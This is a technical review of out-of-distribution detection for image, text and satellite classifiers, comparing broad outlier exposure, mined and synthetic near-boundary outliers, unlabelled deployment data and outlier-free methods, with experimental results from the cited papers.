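The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers closely. After exposure to natural photographs, the house-number classifier's false positive rate on emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg as the training outliers changed the AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%. The emoji task was easy, however, because house numbers look unlike most other images. Even without exposure, the classifier had an AUROC of 96.4% on the icons.

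Far fewer than 50,000 outlier images can be enough. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection, in which the normal data have no class labels. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate one class of ImageNet photographs from random other images. With about 256 outliers, it beat the best earlier method, which used no outliers and had an AUROC of 91.6%. With the full outlier collection, it reached 97.7%. More outlier classes generally improved detection, although a single class worked fairly well.

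The number of outliers a detector needs depends on the normal data. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all the classes but one as normal, the detector needed more outliers to do well. With very few outliers, the result also depends heavily on which ones are used. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they searched for the best and worst single outlier image to train with. The binary classifier's average AUROC was 75.5% with the best images and 26.3% with the worst. A few randomly chosen outliers could give a result anywhere between these, and a larger, varied set reduces the risk of a poor one.

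Ming, Fan and Li (2022), however, argue in *POEM* that most outliers drawn at random from large collections are uninformative and that training should concentrate on those near the boundary.

Natural photographs help little on some tasks, however many are used. When Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet-22K as outliers for spotting defects in factory products, their binary classifier reached an AUROC of about 66%, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method. Changing the number of outliers had little effect. Pictures of cats and trucks are varied, but they don't differ from a good screw in the way a damaged screw does. An outlier set therefore has to vary in ways that matter for the task, and having many images or classes doesn't guarantee that.

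### When later outliers differ from the training outliers

The main objection to broad outliers is that a detector may still fit the particular outliers it was trained on. *GAFD-CC* (2025), which proposes a detector that needs no outliers, argues that outlier exposure depends on how representative the collection is and can bias a detector toward the kinds of outlier it has seen. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that a detector tends to overfit the differences between the outlier dataset and the normal one. *AP-OOD*, whose detector improves with outliers, also warns that the training outliers determine the shape of the boundary, which may be wrong for the outliers met in use.

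Supporters can reply that the outlier set should be wider. Collecting more data can widen it, but several methods try to get more variety from the data already available. Two of these methods have mathematical guarantees, each based on a different idea of what makes a set wider.

### Widening the set by distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the gap between training and test outliers with the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that one would have to move the training outliers to turn them into the test outliers, using the cheapest possible plan. For the normal distributions N(3,1) and N(6,1), for instance, it is 3. With high probability, a network trained with outlier exposure satisfies:

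R ≤ min [ R_in + α R_train ] + α L W + sampling error

R is the network's expected loss on normal data plus α times its expected loss on the test outliers. The minimum is the lowest total loss that any network of this kind could achieve on normal data and training outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance, and L is an upper limit on how fast the outlier loss can change as the input changes. The sampling error shrinks with more data.

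The guarantee requires losses that are bounded and change at a rate of at most L. Deep networks can react sharply to small changes in their input, so L may be large and the bound loose. A greater distance also weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make detection worse. In the one-dimensional example, a detector trained on outliers around 3 found those around 6 more easily than those around 3.

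To reduce the effect of the distance, Wang and colleagues train against the worst distribution of outliers within a chosen distance ρ of the training outliers. This replaces W in the bound with W − ρ, or with zero if ρ is larger than W. Searching all such distributions directly is impossible, but an equivalent form of the problem allows a separate search around each outlier. Their method, DAL, does this in the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits:

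1. Add a small random shift to the features of each training outlier.
2. Adjust the shift in ten steps to make the outlier loss as large as possible, minus a penalty for the size of the shift.
3. Train the network to give uncertain outputs on the shifted features.
4. Raise the penalty if the average shift is larger than ρ, and lower it if the average is smaller.

A large ρ covers more possible outliers but makes the training task harder. In the one-dimensional example, the normal data follow N(0,1), the training outliers N(3,1) and the test outliers N(−3,1). Covering the test outliers requires a ρ of 6, but the normal data are only 3 away from the training outliers, so the network would have to be both confident and uncertain about the same inputs. No choice of ρ solves this problem, but adding a few real outliers to the left of the normal data would.

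DAL clearly improved on ordinary outlier exposure in experiments. Wang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers and reported the other version of FPR95, the share of outliers missed, so their figures cannot be compared with those from 2018.

| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of five sets | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 29.4% | 25.5% |
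| CIFAR-100 | Average of five sets | 43.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.7% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 54.3% | 49.4% |

The gain was largest on house numbers and much smaller on scenes. On CIFAR-100, the best method that used no outliers missed 45.2% of outliers on average, almost as good as ordinary outlier exposure, so most of the advantage over that method comes from the wider search. But the experiments cannot show how to choose ρ for unknown outliers, because Wang and colleagues tuned it on held-out normal data and training outliers, which contain no information about how far away later outliers will be.

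### Widening the set by class

Yao and colleagues define diversity by meaning rather than distance. One outlier set is more diverse than another if it contains all the other set's classes and at least one new class. Their main theorem is that training on the more diverse set gives an upper bound on detection error no higher than training on the other set does.

The proof considers every detector that makes the fewest possible errors on the training data. These detectors do equally well in training, so the bound must cover the one that does worst on the test data. A detector that classifies every outlier in the larger set correctly also does so for the smaller set. Adding classes can therefore only remove candidates, so the highest test error among those that remain cannot be higher than before.

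In the one-dimensional example, ignoring the small overlap between the groups, suppose all the training outliers are around 3. A detector that flags values above 1.5 fits them, and so does one that flags values more than 1.5 from zero in either direction. The first misses every outlier around −3, and adding training outliers there rules it out.

The theorem supports the case for broad outliers only weakly. It compares upper bounds, which may be equal, so it does not prove that the actual error falls. It applies only when one set contains the other, so it cannot help an engineer choose between two different collections of the same size. The argument also depends on there being a detector that makes no errors on the larger set. If the network can reduce mistakes on some classes only by making more on others, the best detector for the larger set may not be among the best for the smaller one.

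Because varied outliers are expensive to collect, Yao and colleagues' method, diverseMix, creates new ones by blending pairs of existing ones. A blended image is λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are outliers and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. (This λ is not the outlier weight in the loss.) The method first scores both outliers with the current network, then draws λ from a distribution that favours the one that scores as more normal. If that outlier's relative score is 0.8, it makes up 80% of the blend on average. The network then trains on the blends as outliers.

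The guarantee for blending depends on the assumption that a sufficiently even mix of two classes belongs to neither. This is plausible for an image of a half-transparent truck laid over a cat. But a blend can be new without resembling any input a deployed detector will receive, so the assumption does not show whether blends are useful.

The diverseMix experiments suggest that blending outliers is useful. On CIFAR-100, detectors trained with diverseMix missed an average of 8.5% of outliers, compared with 12.6% for blending with purely random weights. Changes that left the subject of each outlier recognisable did worse, at 19.9% for added noise and 24.4% for altered colours, so new content apparently helped more than new pixel patterns.

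Yao and colleagues got a more complicated result from a larger test, which used 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and the other 800 as training outliers. The far outliers included textures and nature photographs.

| Method | Near outliers missed | Far outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Dirichlet prior network | 63.4% | 61.3% |
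| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

Ordinary outlier exposure improved detection of near outliers. It did not reduce the share of far outliers missed, although their AUROC rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. In the 2018 results, detection of near outliers had mostly improved least. The results probably differ because the 800 training classes here resemble the near outliers, whereas the 2018 training outliers, from Tiny Images and ImageNet-22K, had a wider range of content. The 800 classes are diverse by the theorem's definition, but they all come from ImageNet, and training on them did not prepare the network equally well for other kinds of outliers.

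### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the 2018 findings on diversity and size more than the finding that training outliers need not resemble later ones. Researchers have had to use smaller collections anyway. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer used because it contained offensive and prejudicial pictures. They replaced it with 300,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues had selected from it.

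The most direct recent test of diversity comes from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), which trains object detectors on street scenes with outliers painted into them. ChatGPT generated the list of 90 kinds of object to paint, 20 of which also appear in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's performance by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing 20 kinds that were not in the test sets lowered it by less than one point. Another detector lost 4.1 points on one test set. The paper attributes the losses to reduced variety. The slightly larger drop without the shared objects suggests that having seen them also helped a little, but most of the first detector's ability carried over to new kinds of object.

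More outliers still help with text, at least when the collection of outliers is small. *AP-OOD* trains a detector for a news-summarising model on 100,000 normal texts and between zero and 10,000 outliers from a large collection of web text. Detection improved as the number of outliers grew. But with no outliers, the detector already had an average AUROC of 98.9% across four test sets, which left little room for improvement.

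The gain can also be small when the test outliers are close to the normal data. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, training on outliers raised the AUROC for single-variable series only from 93.9% to 94.1% on near outliers of a kind the detector had not seen in training. The network trained without outliers was again strong, so the small gain may be partly because few easy improvements remained.

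Newer methods still depend on broad outlier collections in much the same way. Shen and colleagues compress the network's features in two ways, one fitted to normal data and the other to training outliers, and score an input by which of the two reconstructs it better. Both may reconstruct an input poorly if it is unlike either group, and the difference between their errors is then little help in judging the input.

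Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a varied set of photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most semantic shifts, where the objects are unfamiliar, but not on handwritten digits, probably because these look so different from natural photographs. This contrasts with the 2018 result on emojis. The classifier also became more than 10% less accurate on images with a covariate shift, where familiar objects look different.

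## The case for targeted outliers

Supporters of targeted outliers argue that most examples in a broad collection look nothing like the inputs a detector confuses with normal data, so training should focus on more useful ones. Some choose or construct outliers close to the in-distribution data. Others take them from the inputs a deployed system receives, since these are what it will have to flag.

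### Why easy outliers teach little

A network learns from an input only to the extent that its output for that input is wrong. If a discriminator outputs the probability that an input is an outlier, the cross-entropy gradient at its logit for a training outlier has a magnitude of one minus that probability. The magnitude is 0.01 for an outlier already at 0.99, and fifty times as large for one at 0.50. If most of a web collection soon reaches 0.99, most of the training time goes to images that barely change the network.

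*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why outliers close to the normal data help, using two classes of points in a plane. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide stayed overconfident in areas near the normal data. One trained with 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide was confident only around the normal data and uncertain across the rest of the larger square. Covering the larger square as densely as the smaller one would take 625 outliers. In ten dimensions, with the same ratio of widths, it would take about 950,000.

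This argument depends on limited data. With unlimited data, the closeness of the training outliers may not affect the ranking. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the normal data follow N(0,1) and the training outliers follow N(d,1). The logarithm of the density ratio is then dx − d²/2, which increases with x for every positive d. Training outliers centred on 1 therefore produce the same ranking as those centred on 3, and both detectors fail on outliers at −3. Moving the centre from 3 to 1 only shifts the point where the two densities are equal from 1.5 to 0.5, which tightens the boundary on that side but not on the other.

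### Generating outliers near the classes

Lee and colleagues generated their outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. An ordinary generator ends up imitating its training data. To get images just outside the data instead, Lee and colleagues trained the GAN together with the classifier, repeating three steps:

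1. Train the discriminator to separate in-distribution images from generated ones.
2. Train the generator to make images that the discriminator takes for real and to which the classifier gives nearly equal probabilities for all classes.
3. Train the classifier on its labelled data as usual, and to give uniform outputs on the generated images.

The two goals in step 2 conflict. Realistic images tend to belong clearly to one class, so the classifier is confident about them. Images far from the data may leave the classifier uncertain, but the discriminator easily classifies them as generated. Images at the edge of the data are the best compromise. The classifier's loss in step 3 differs from the outlier exposure loss only by a constant, log K, so the novelty was the source of the outliers.

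The table shows how many photographs of scenes a CIFAR-10 classifier detected, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

| Training outliers | Scenes detected |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0% |
| House numbers | 10.5% |
| Generated | 39.1% |

The classifier trained with house numbers detected 99.8% of new house numbers but fewer scenes than an ordinary classifier. Generated outliers did much better, but from a weak starting point, an AUROC of only 40.7% on scenes. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each set of test outliers, which a designer cannot do without knowing the outliers in advance.

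Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with the published code, its default settings and a single network for all test sets. These figures measure false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 66.6% |
| Generated | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| Generated, then real | 11.8% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, training on generated outliers raised the AUROC slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%, but increased false alarms by five percentage points. Fine-tuning the same network on 80 Million Tiny Images then cut false alarms by about two thirds. The generated outliers had therefore missed most of the possible improvement, though the experiment does not show how real outliers would have done alone, because the network had already trained on generated ones.

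One reason may be poor coverage. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tested the same kind of GAN on points in a plane and found that the generated outliers lay close to the normal data but followed only part of its boundary, even after much tuning. The generator's loss rewards outliers that leave the classifier uncertain, even if they are all in one place. Covering the whole boundary is likely to be even harder for images.

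### Mining a pool of real outliers

Outlier mining avoids the generator by picking the most useful examples from a large pool of real images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, select a new set of training outliers for every epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the pool.
2. Score them with the current detector and sort them, starting with those that look most normal.
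3. Skip a fraction q of the list and take the next 100,000 images as training outliers.
4. Train the classifier with one extra class for outliers. For half of each batch, first alter the outliers slightly to make the detector's error as large as possible.

The candidate outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The network trains on the hardest quarter of them when q = 0 and on the easiest quarter when q = 0.75. The table gives the average share of outliers missed on six test sets, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

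| In-distribution data | q = 0 | q = 0.125 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% |

The easiest outliers never gave the best result, but the hardest ones gave the worst result on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the outlier pool. Mining ranks these among the hardest outliers because they are practically normal images, and training on them teaches the network to be uncertain about its own in-distribution data. The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers, since the pool contains nothing similar to them.

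An engineer therefore has to choose q without knowing the test outliers. Chen and colleagues used validation outliers from the same pool to choose q = 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but q = 0.125 would have missed fewer test outliers.

A cleaner pool reduces this problem. When Chen and colleagues switched to shrunken ImageNet photographs, which include far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 was best for all three datasets. The share of outliers missed on CIFAR-100 fell from 32.3% to 15.5%. Switching from random selection to mining in the original pool had lowered that share from 51.5% to 32.3%, so changing the pool helped almost as much as introducing mining.

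Chen and colleagues also tested defences against attackers, who can alter an outlier slightly so that a detector accepts it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary outlier exposure and mining without step 4's altered images both missed 99.9% of outliers altered in this way. Training on altered but randomly selected outliers reduced the figure to 44.3%, and combining altered outliers with mining reduced it to 20.6%.

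They support mining with a theorem about normal data that follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with a margin γ between them and the outliers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning a good detector takes about d/γ² examples from normal data alone, but only d/γ⁴ with a large supply of mined outliers. For 10,000 dimensions and a margin of about 3.2, that means 100 examples instead of 1,000. The proof covers only pools that include outliers on every side of the normal data.

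#### Posterior sampling

Sorting candidates by the current detector's score can also go wrong early in training, when the detector may be wrong about where the boundary lies. It then keeps selecting outliers around the wrong place. Ming and colleagues address this by keeping a range of plausible boundaries. They score an image with a linear function of its features, f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) holds the features and w the weights. The target score is 3 for outliers and −3 for normal images, so images with f(x) close to zero are near the boundary.

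Their method maintains a posterior distribution over w, which narrows as data accumulate. At the start of each epoch, it draws one w from this distribution and selects the 50,000 images, out of 400,000 candidates, whose f(x) is closest to zero. The network trains on these images, and the method then updates the posterior using features from the last four epochs. Where w is still uncertain, the boundary varies from draw to draw, so the method selects images that a single best estimate would miss. This is Thompson sampling, which balances exploration against immediate gain.

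The table compares the share of outliers each method missed, again at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. All methods used shrunken ImageNet photographs. "Greedy" is the mining method of Chen and colleagues without the altered images.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.62% | 19.25% | 5.0 hours |
| Greedy | 4.38% | 19.96% | 7.4 hours |
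| Posterior sampling | 2.54% | 15.14% | 10.3 hours |

Random selection and posterior sampling both used the energy loss, so their results differ because of the choice of outliers. Training on three times as many random outliers lowered the CIFAR-100 figure only to 19.19% and took 8.9 hours, so the number of outliers does not explain posterior sampling's gain. The greedy method used a different loss, which makes its result harder to interpret. Still, it had no advantage on CIFAR-100, whereas Chen and colleagues got a large gain from mining Tiny Images, so mining seems to help most when the pool is poor.

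### Synthesising features instead of images

Mining still requires a suitable pool, which many fields lack. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, return to synthetic outliers but skip the images. They generate a network's features directly, and there are far fewer of these than there are pixels. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect recent features for each class and compute each class's mean, along with one covariance matrix for all classes.
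2. Treat each class as a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, draw samples from it, and keep only the least likely ones as virtual outliers.
3. Pass the virtual outliers through the last layer to get their logits and energies.
4. Train a small additional network to tell the energies of virtual outliers from those of real data, while the main network learns its normal task.

Du and colleagues tested this on object detectors, which locate and label objects in a photograph. The outliers were photographs of objects from other categories. The table shows the share of outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal objects.

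| In-distribution data | No outliers, energy score | GAN outliers | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 56.9% | 60.9% | 47.5% |
| Driving scenes | 60.1% | 57.0% | 44.3% |

Training on virtual outliers beat training on generated images by about 13 points on both datasets, without making the detector less accurate at its normal task. The detector still missed nearly half of the outliers.

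The Gaussian assumption limits the usefulness of virtual outliers, because real classes need not form ellipsoids and an unlikely sample from one class may land inside another. If a network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, no scheme for sampling points around the edge of the familiar class can separate them by itself. The network has to learn new features, and virtual outliers provide no new images to learn them from.

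Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that VOS did poorly at image classification on CIFAR-10. It missed 42.4% of outliers, compared with 32.2% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier, and its results varied greatly between runs. They argue that earlier methods sample outliers from too narrow a region and sometimes place them inside the normal classes. Their own method, HamOS, keeps outliers fairly close while making them more varied. It first scales all features to unit length, so that they lie on a sphere, and then proceeds as follows:

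1. Start at the midpoint between the centres of two neighbouring classes.
2. Measure how outlying a point is by its distance to the k-th nearest feature in each of the two classes, averaged over both.
3. Move the point with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle that receives a random push and tends to drift toward more outlying positions.
4. Reject the new position if normal data are too likely there. Otherwise save it as a virtual outlier and continue from it with a new push.

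Each chain produces a series of outliers at different distances from the classes. The table shows the average share missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. CIDER trains a network without using outliers, to pack each class tightly on the sphere.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

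HamOS was the best of the three throughout. Its training includes CIDER's loss, so its lead over CIDER is a better measure of what the virtual outliers add than its lead over an ordinary classifier. HamOS leads CIDER by about six points on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and two on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over an ordinary classifier comes from the compact classes, which require no outliers.

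Later work still looks for outliers near the boundary. The method in *BOOD* (2025) starts from the features of a normal image and changes them in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's loss. Once the predicted class changes, it takes a fixed number of further steps and decodes the features into an image. Because this boundary separates known classes, the features beyond it may represent something unfamiliar or just the neighbouring class, so the number of extra steps matters a great deal. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that near outliers, such as unseen breeds of animal, are the more critical test, and evaluates its synthetic outliers on both near and far outliers.

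### Evidence on closeness itself

The methods above change several things besides closeness. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) test its effect more directly in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outlier exposure on three different sets of outliers. Images of house numbers were the farthest from the normal data, and CIFAR-10 was closer. The closest set came from a GAN that was also trained to make its images look similar to CIFAR-100 images and to make several networks trained on CIFAR-100 disagree about their class. Comparable images made from ImageNet are unrecognisable because they contain patches of familiar objects in an odd order.

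None of the three sets overlapped with the test outliers, which came from Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for two network architectures.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated near outliers | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Closer outliers gave better results with both architectures, though CIFAR-10 and house numbers were almost level on the second architecture. Training on the generated images also helped with far outliers, raising the ResNet-50's AUROC on house numbers from 81.0% to 87.0%, compared with 83.0% for training on CIFAR-10. This supports the idea that a boundary learned close to the data also works further away.

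The three sets differ in variety as well as closeness. House numbers show ten digits and CIFAR-10 shows ten kinds of object, while the generator learned from images of a hundred classes. Other experiments have linked diversity to better detection, so the generated set may have worked best partly because it was more diverse. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test a broad collection such as Tiny Images, so their results don't show whether near outliers are better than broad ones.

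In the 2018 text experiments, outlier text worked better when it was processed to resemble the task data. This also seems to favour close outliers, but the benefit probably came from closeness in form, which an outlier can have while still being far from the task data in meaning.

In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest training outliers more weight. The network got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise and other inputs without plausible local detail. They concluded that a detector does not necessarily learn every useful cue from close outliers. One likely reason is that a network trained mostly on outliers near the boundary has to extrapolate to everything beyond it. Mixing hard and easy outliers would be a simple precaution, and the varied distances of the outliers in HamOS serve a similar purpose.

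### Learning from what a deployed system receives

A deployed system collects examples of its own outliers. A wildlife camera, for instance, records the animals its classifier knows, but also some that it doesn't. These records need no generator and resemble future inputs more than web photographs do. The difficulty is that they are an unlabelled mixture of normal inputs and outliers. If a fraction π of the inputs are outliers, the density of the mixture, often called wild data, is:

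p_wild(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

Labels turn out to be unnecessary in principle. Suppose a discriminator learns to separate labelled normal data from wild data. It then learns the ratio

p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π p_out(x)/p_in(x)

For any π above zero, this ratio increases with p_out/p_in, so it ranks inputs exactly as a discriminator trained on labelled outliers would, but the signal is weaker. With π = 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 where there are no outliers and 1.9 where outliers are ten times as dense as normal data, compared with 0 and 10 for labelled outliers. Rarer outliers make this difference smaller, so detecting it takes more data.

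Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called WOODS, in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. It trains a classifier and a detector together by solving a constrained problem:

- Minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts as normal.
- Flag no more than a fixed share, such as 5%, of the labelled normal inputs.
- Keep the classification loss below a set limit.

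The false-alarm constraint makes the unlabelled data useful. If 1,000 wild inputs contain 900 normal ones and 100 outliers, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 45 of the normal ones, however many outliers it catches. If it flags 105 inputs in total, about 60 are outliers, and if it flags 135, about 90 are. Flagging more inputs at the same false alarm rate therefore means catching more outliers, although nobody knows which inputs they are. Since counts don't change smoothly with a network's weights, WOODS replaces them with smooth losses during training.

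Wild data may also include covariate-shifted inputs, which belong to familiar classes but look different, such as a known animal photographed in fog. A discriminator between labelled and wild data would learn to flag these too. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds them to the mixture as a third component. Its method, SCONE, requires labelled normal data to lie well inside the accepted region. This margin leaves room for the shifted inputs, which the classifier should still label, while the detector flags new classes.

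Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a third method, SAL, in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* For each wild input, they compute the gradient, which shows how the classifier's weights would have to change to fit that input and its predicted label. They then find the main direction in which these gradients deviate from the average gradient on labelled data. They treat wild inputs whose gradients deviate strongly in that direction as candidate outliers, and train a binary classifier to separate them from the labelled data.

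The theory of SAL gives upper limits on the share of inputs that the first stage puts in the wrong group and on the error of the final classifier trained in the second. These limits are small when there are enough data, the original classifier fits its task well, and outliers produce sufficiently different gradients from normal inputs. An engineer cannot easily check the last condition without labelled outliers. For new outliers, the guarantee holds only if they come from the same distribution as those in the wild data.

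### Surrogate labels for satellite images

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, apply a simpler version of this approach to satellite images. Their method, TARDIS, leaves the existing model unchanged and adds a small detector that uses its internal activations:

1. Run labelled normal images and unlabelled wild images through the model and record the activations of one layer.
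2. Group all the activations into clusters of similar images.
3. If normal images make up at least a tenth of a cluster, label its wild images as normal. Otherwise label them as outliers.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict these surrogate labels from the activations.

They tested TARDIS in 17 set-ups where they knew the true labels, using land-cover images from Europe and photographs of disaster areas. As an upper bound, they trained the same linear classifier on the true labels. Its AUROC was significantly higher than TARDIS's in only four set-ups. The table shows five of the 17.

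| Outliers | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with surrogate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seas and lakes | 100% | 100% |
| Forest | 99% | 97% |
| Eastern Europe, after training on western Europe | 91% | 89% |
| Rivers | 87% | 81% |
| Highways | 63% | 56% |

Highways are hard to detect even with true labels, because the activations differ little between highways and the other nine kinds of land cover. Better surrogate labels would therefore not help much.

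The small gap between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wild data in these tests consisted entirely of outliers. Labelling every wild image as an outlier would have given perfect training labels. In real use, the clusters have to separate normal wild images from outliers, and the tests did not measure how well they do this.

The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95% for TARDIS on the ten withheld land-cover classes, against 93% for the best method that uses no wild data. But their ten separate results average only 87.5% with surrogate labels, and 90.8% even with true labels.

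Choosing the layer is also difficult. The supplement to *Distribution Shifts at Scale* explains that each controlled experiment used the layer that performed best in it, which an engineer can find only with labelled outliers. In a test with floods in Nepal as training data and floods in the American Midwest as outliers, FPR95 ranged from 9% to 100% across the ten layers tried.

Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS, without outlier labels, to a model that outlines farm fields in satellite images. The model's training data come from 24 regions. They combined 500 of these training images with 1,200 images from random places on land. TARDIS labelled deserts and polar regions as outliers more often than other places, which is plausible because the training images mostly show moist farmland. It can screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. A map of the outliers can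 show where to collect more training data, but it cannot be used to measure the detector's error rate without true labels.

### Today's outliers and tomorrow's

Deployment data contain only the outliers that have already arrived. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a tenth of the deployment inputs are outliers from N(3,1) and the rest are normal. A discriminator trained on this mixture ranks inputs in the same order as the one-sided detector, so it also fails if later outliers come from N(−3,1).

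Retraining can fix this, and Ekim and colleagues note that TARDIS needs a fair number of wild images and periodic updates to its clusters. But an update can use a new kind of outlier only after the old detector has already had to handle enough examples of it. This delay may be acceptable for a map of farm fields, where nobody has to act on each image immediately, but it is harder to accept in a self-driving car, where the first unfamiliar object on the road may cause an accident.

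## The case for training without outliers

A detector's boundary always depends on which outliers it was trained on, whether they come from the web, a generator or last month's deployment data. In the one-dimensional example, training on outliers from one side slightly improved detection on that side but made it far worse on the other. Supporters of training without outliers would therefore focus on describing the in-distribution data well, using features that place unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones.

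There is also a practical argument for training without outliers. In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) consider it very hard to collect a representative set of outliers. Anyone who trained a classifier, however, already has its training data.

### Distance in feature space

A simple detector trained without outliers measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Dimitrić and colleagues use the average distance to the five nearest training images. They trained a classifier on 27 urban classes of aerial and satellite images, such as airports and car parks, and used 18 mostly rural classes, such as forests and lakes, as test outliers. The table shows the share of outliers missed with the most accurate of their four classifiers, at the threshold that accepts 95% of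 normal images.

| Test outliers | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rural scenes | 49.6% | 20.8% |
| Everyday objects | 49.1% | 4.1% |
| Food | 46.6% | 1.0% |
| Other scenes, second aerial collection | 49.0% | 29.4% |

Both columns use the same network, so the difference in results comes only from the score. A plate of food may look more like a stadium than like any other urban class, which is enough for a high softmax probability, but its features can still be far from those of every real stadium. In the last row, the normal images also come from the second collection, which the network was not trained on. They too are further from the training images, which makes outliers harder to pick out.

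The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored training images with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For an input with features z, it is:

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where normal data vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A shift of 5 in the first adds 25/100, or 0.25, to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 25.

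The usual version computes a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. A version without labels uses a single mean for all the data, which can make points between classes look normal. If two equally common classes are centred on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 0. A point at 0 then has a distance of zero, the most normal score possible, although it is five standard deviations from the centre of either class.

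### Evidential and posterior networks

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, as a Dirichlet prior network does, but trains only on in-distribution data. In the original 2018 version, the network outputs a non-negative number for each class, called the evidence, and adding one gives that class's concentration parameter. With three classes, evidence of 100, 0 and 0 gives concentrations of (101, 1, 1), while zero evidence for every class gives (1, 1, 1), the flat distribution. The loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.

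Ideally, an unfamiliar input would produce little evidence for any class, but the loss cannot enforce this because it never includes such an input. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that evidential networks tend to be overconfident on far outliers. The networks' results are also sensitive to the loss term that limits the evidence.

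Dirichlet prior networks correct the overconfidence by training on outliers. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, their success therefore depends on how well those outliers represent the ones met at test time. Posterior networks, introduced in 2020, use a density model instead:

1. Map the input to a short list of features, z.
2. Estimate the density p(z|c) of each class c at that point with a normalising flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one.
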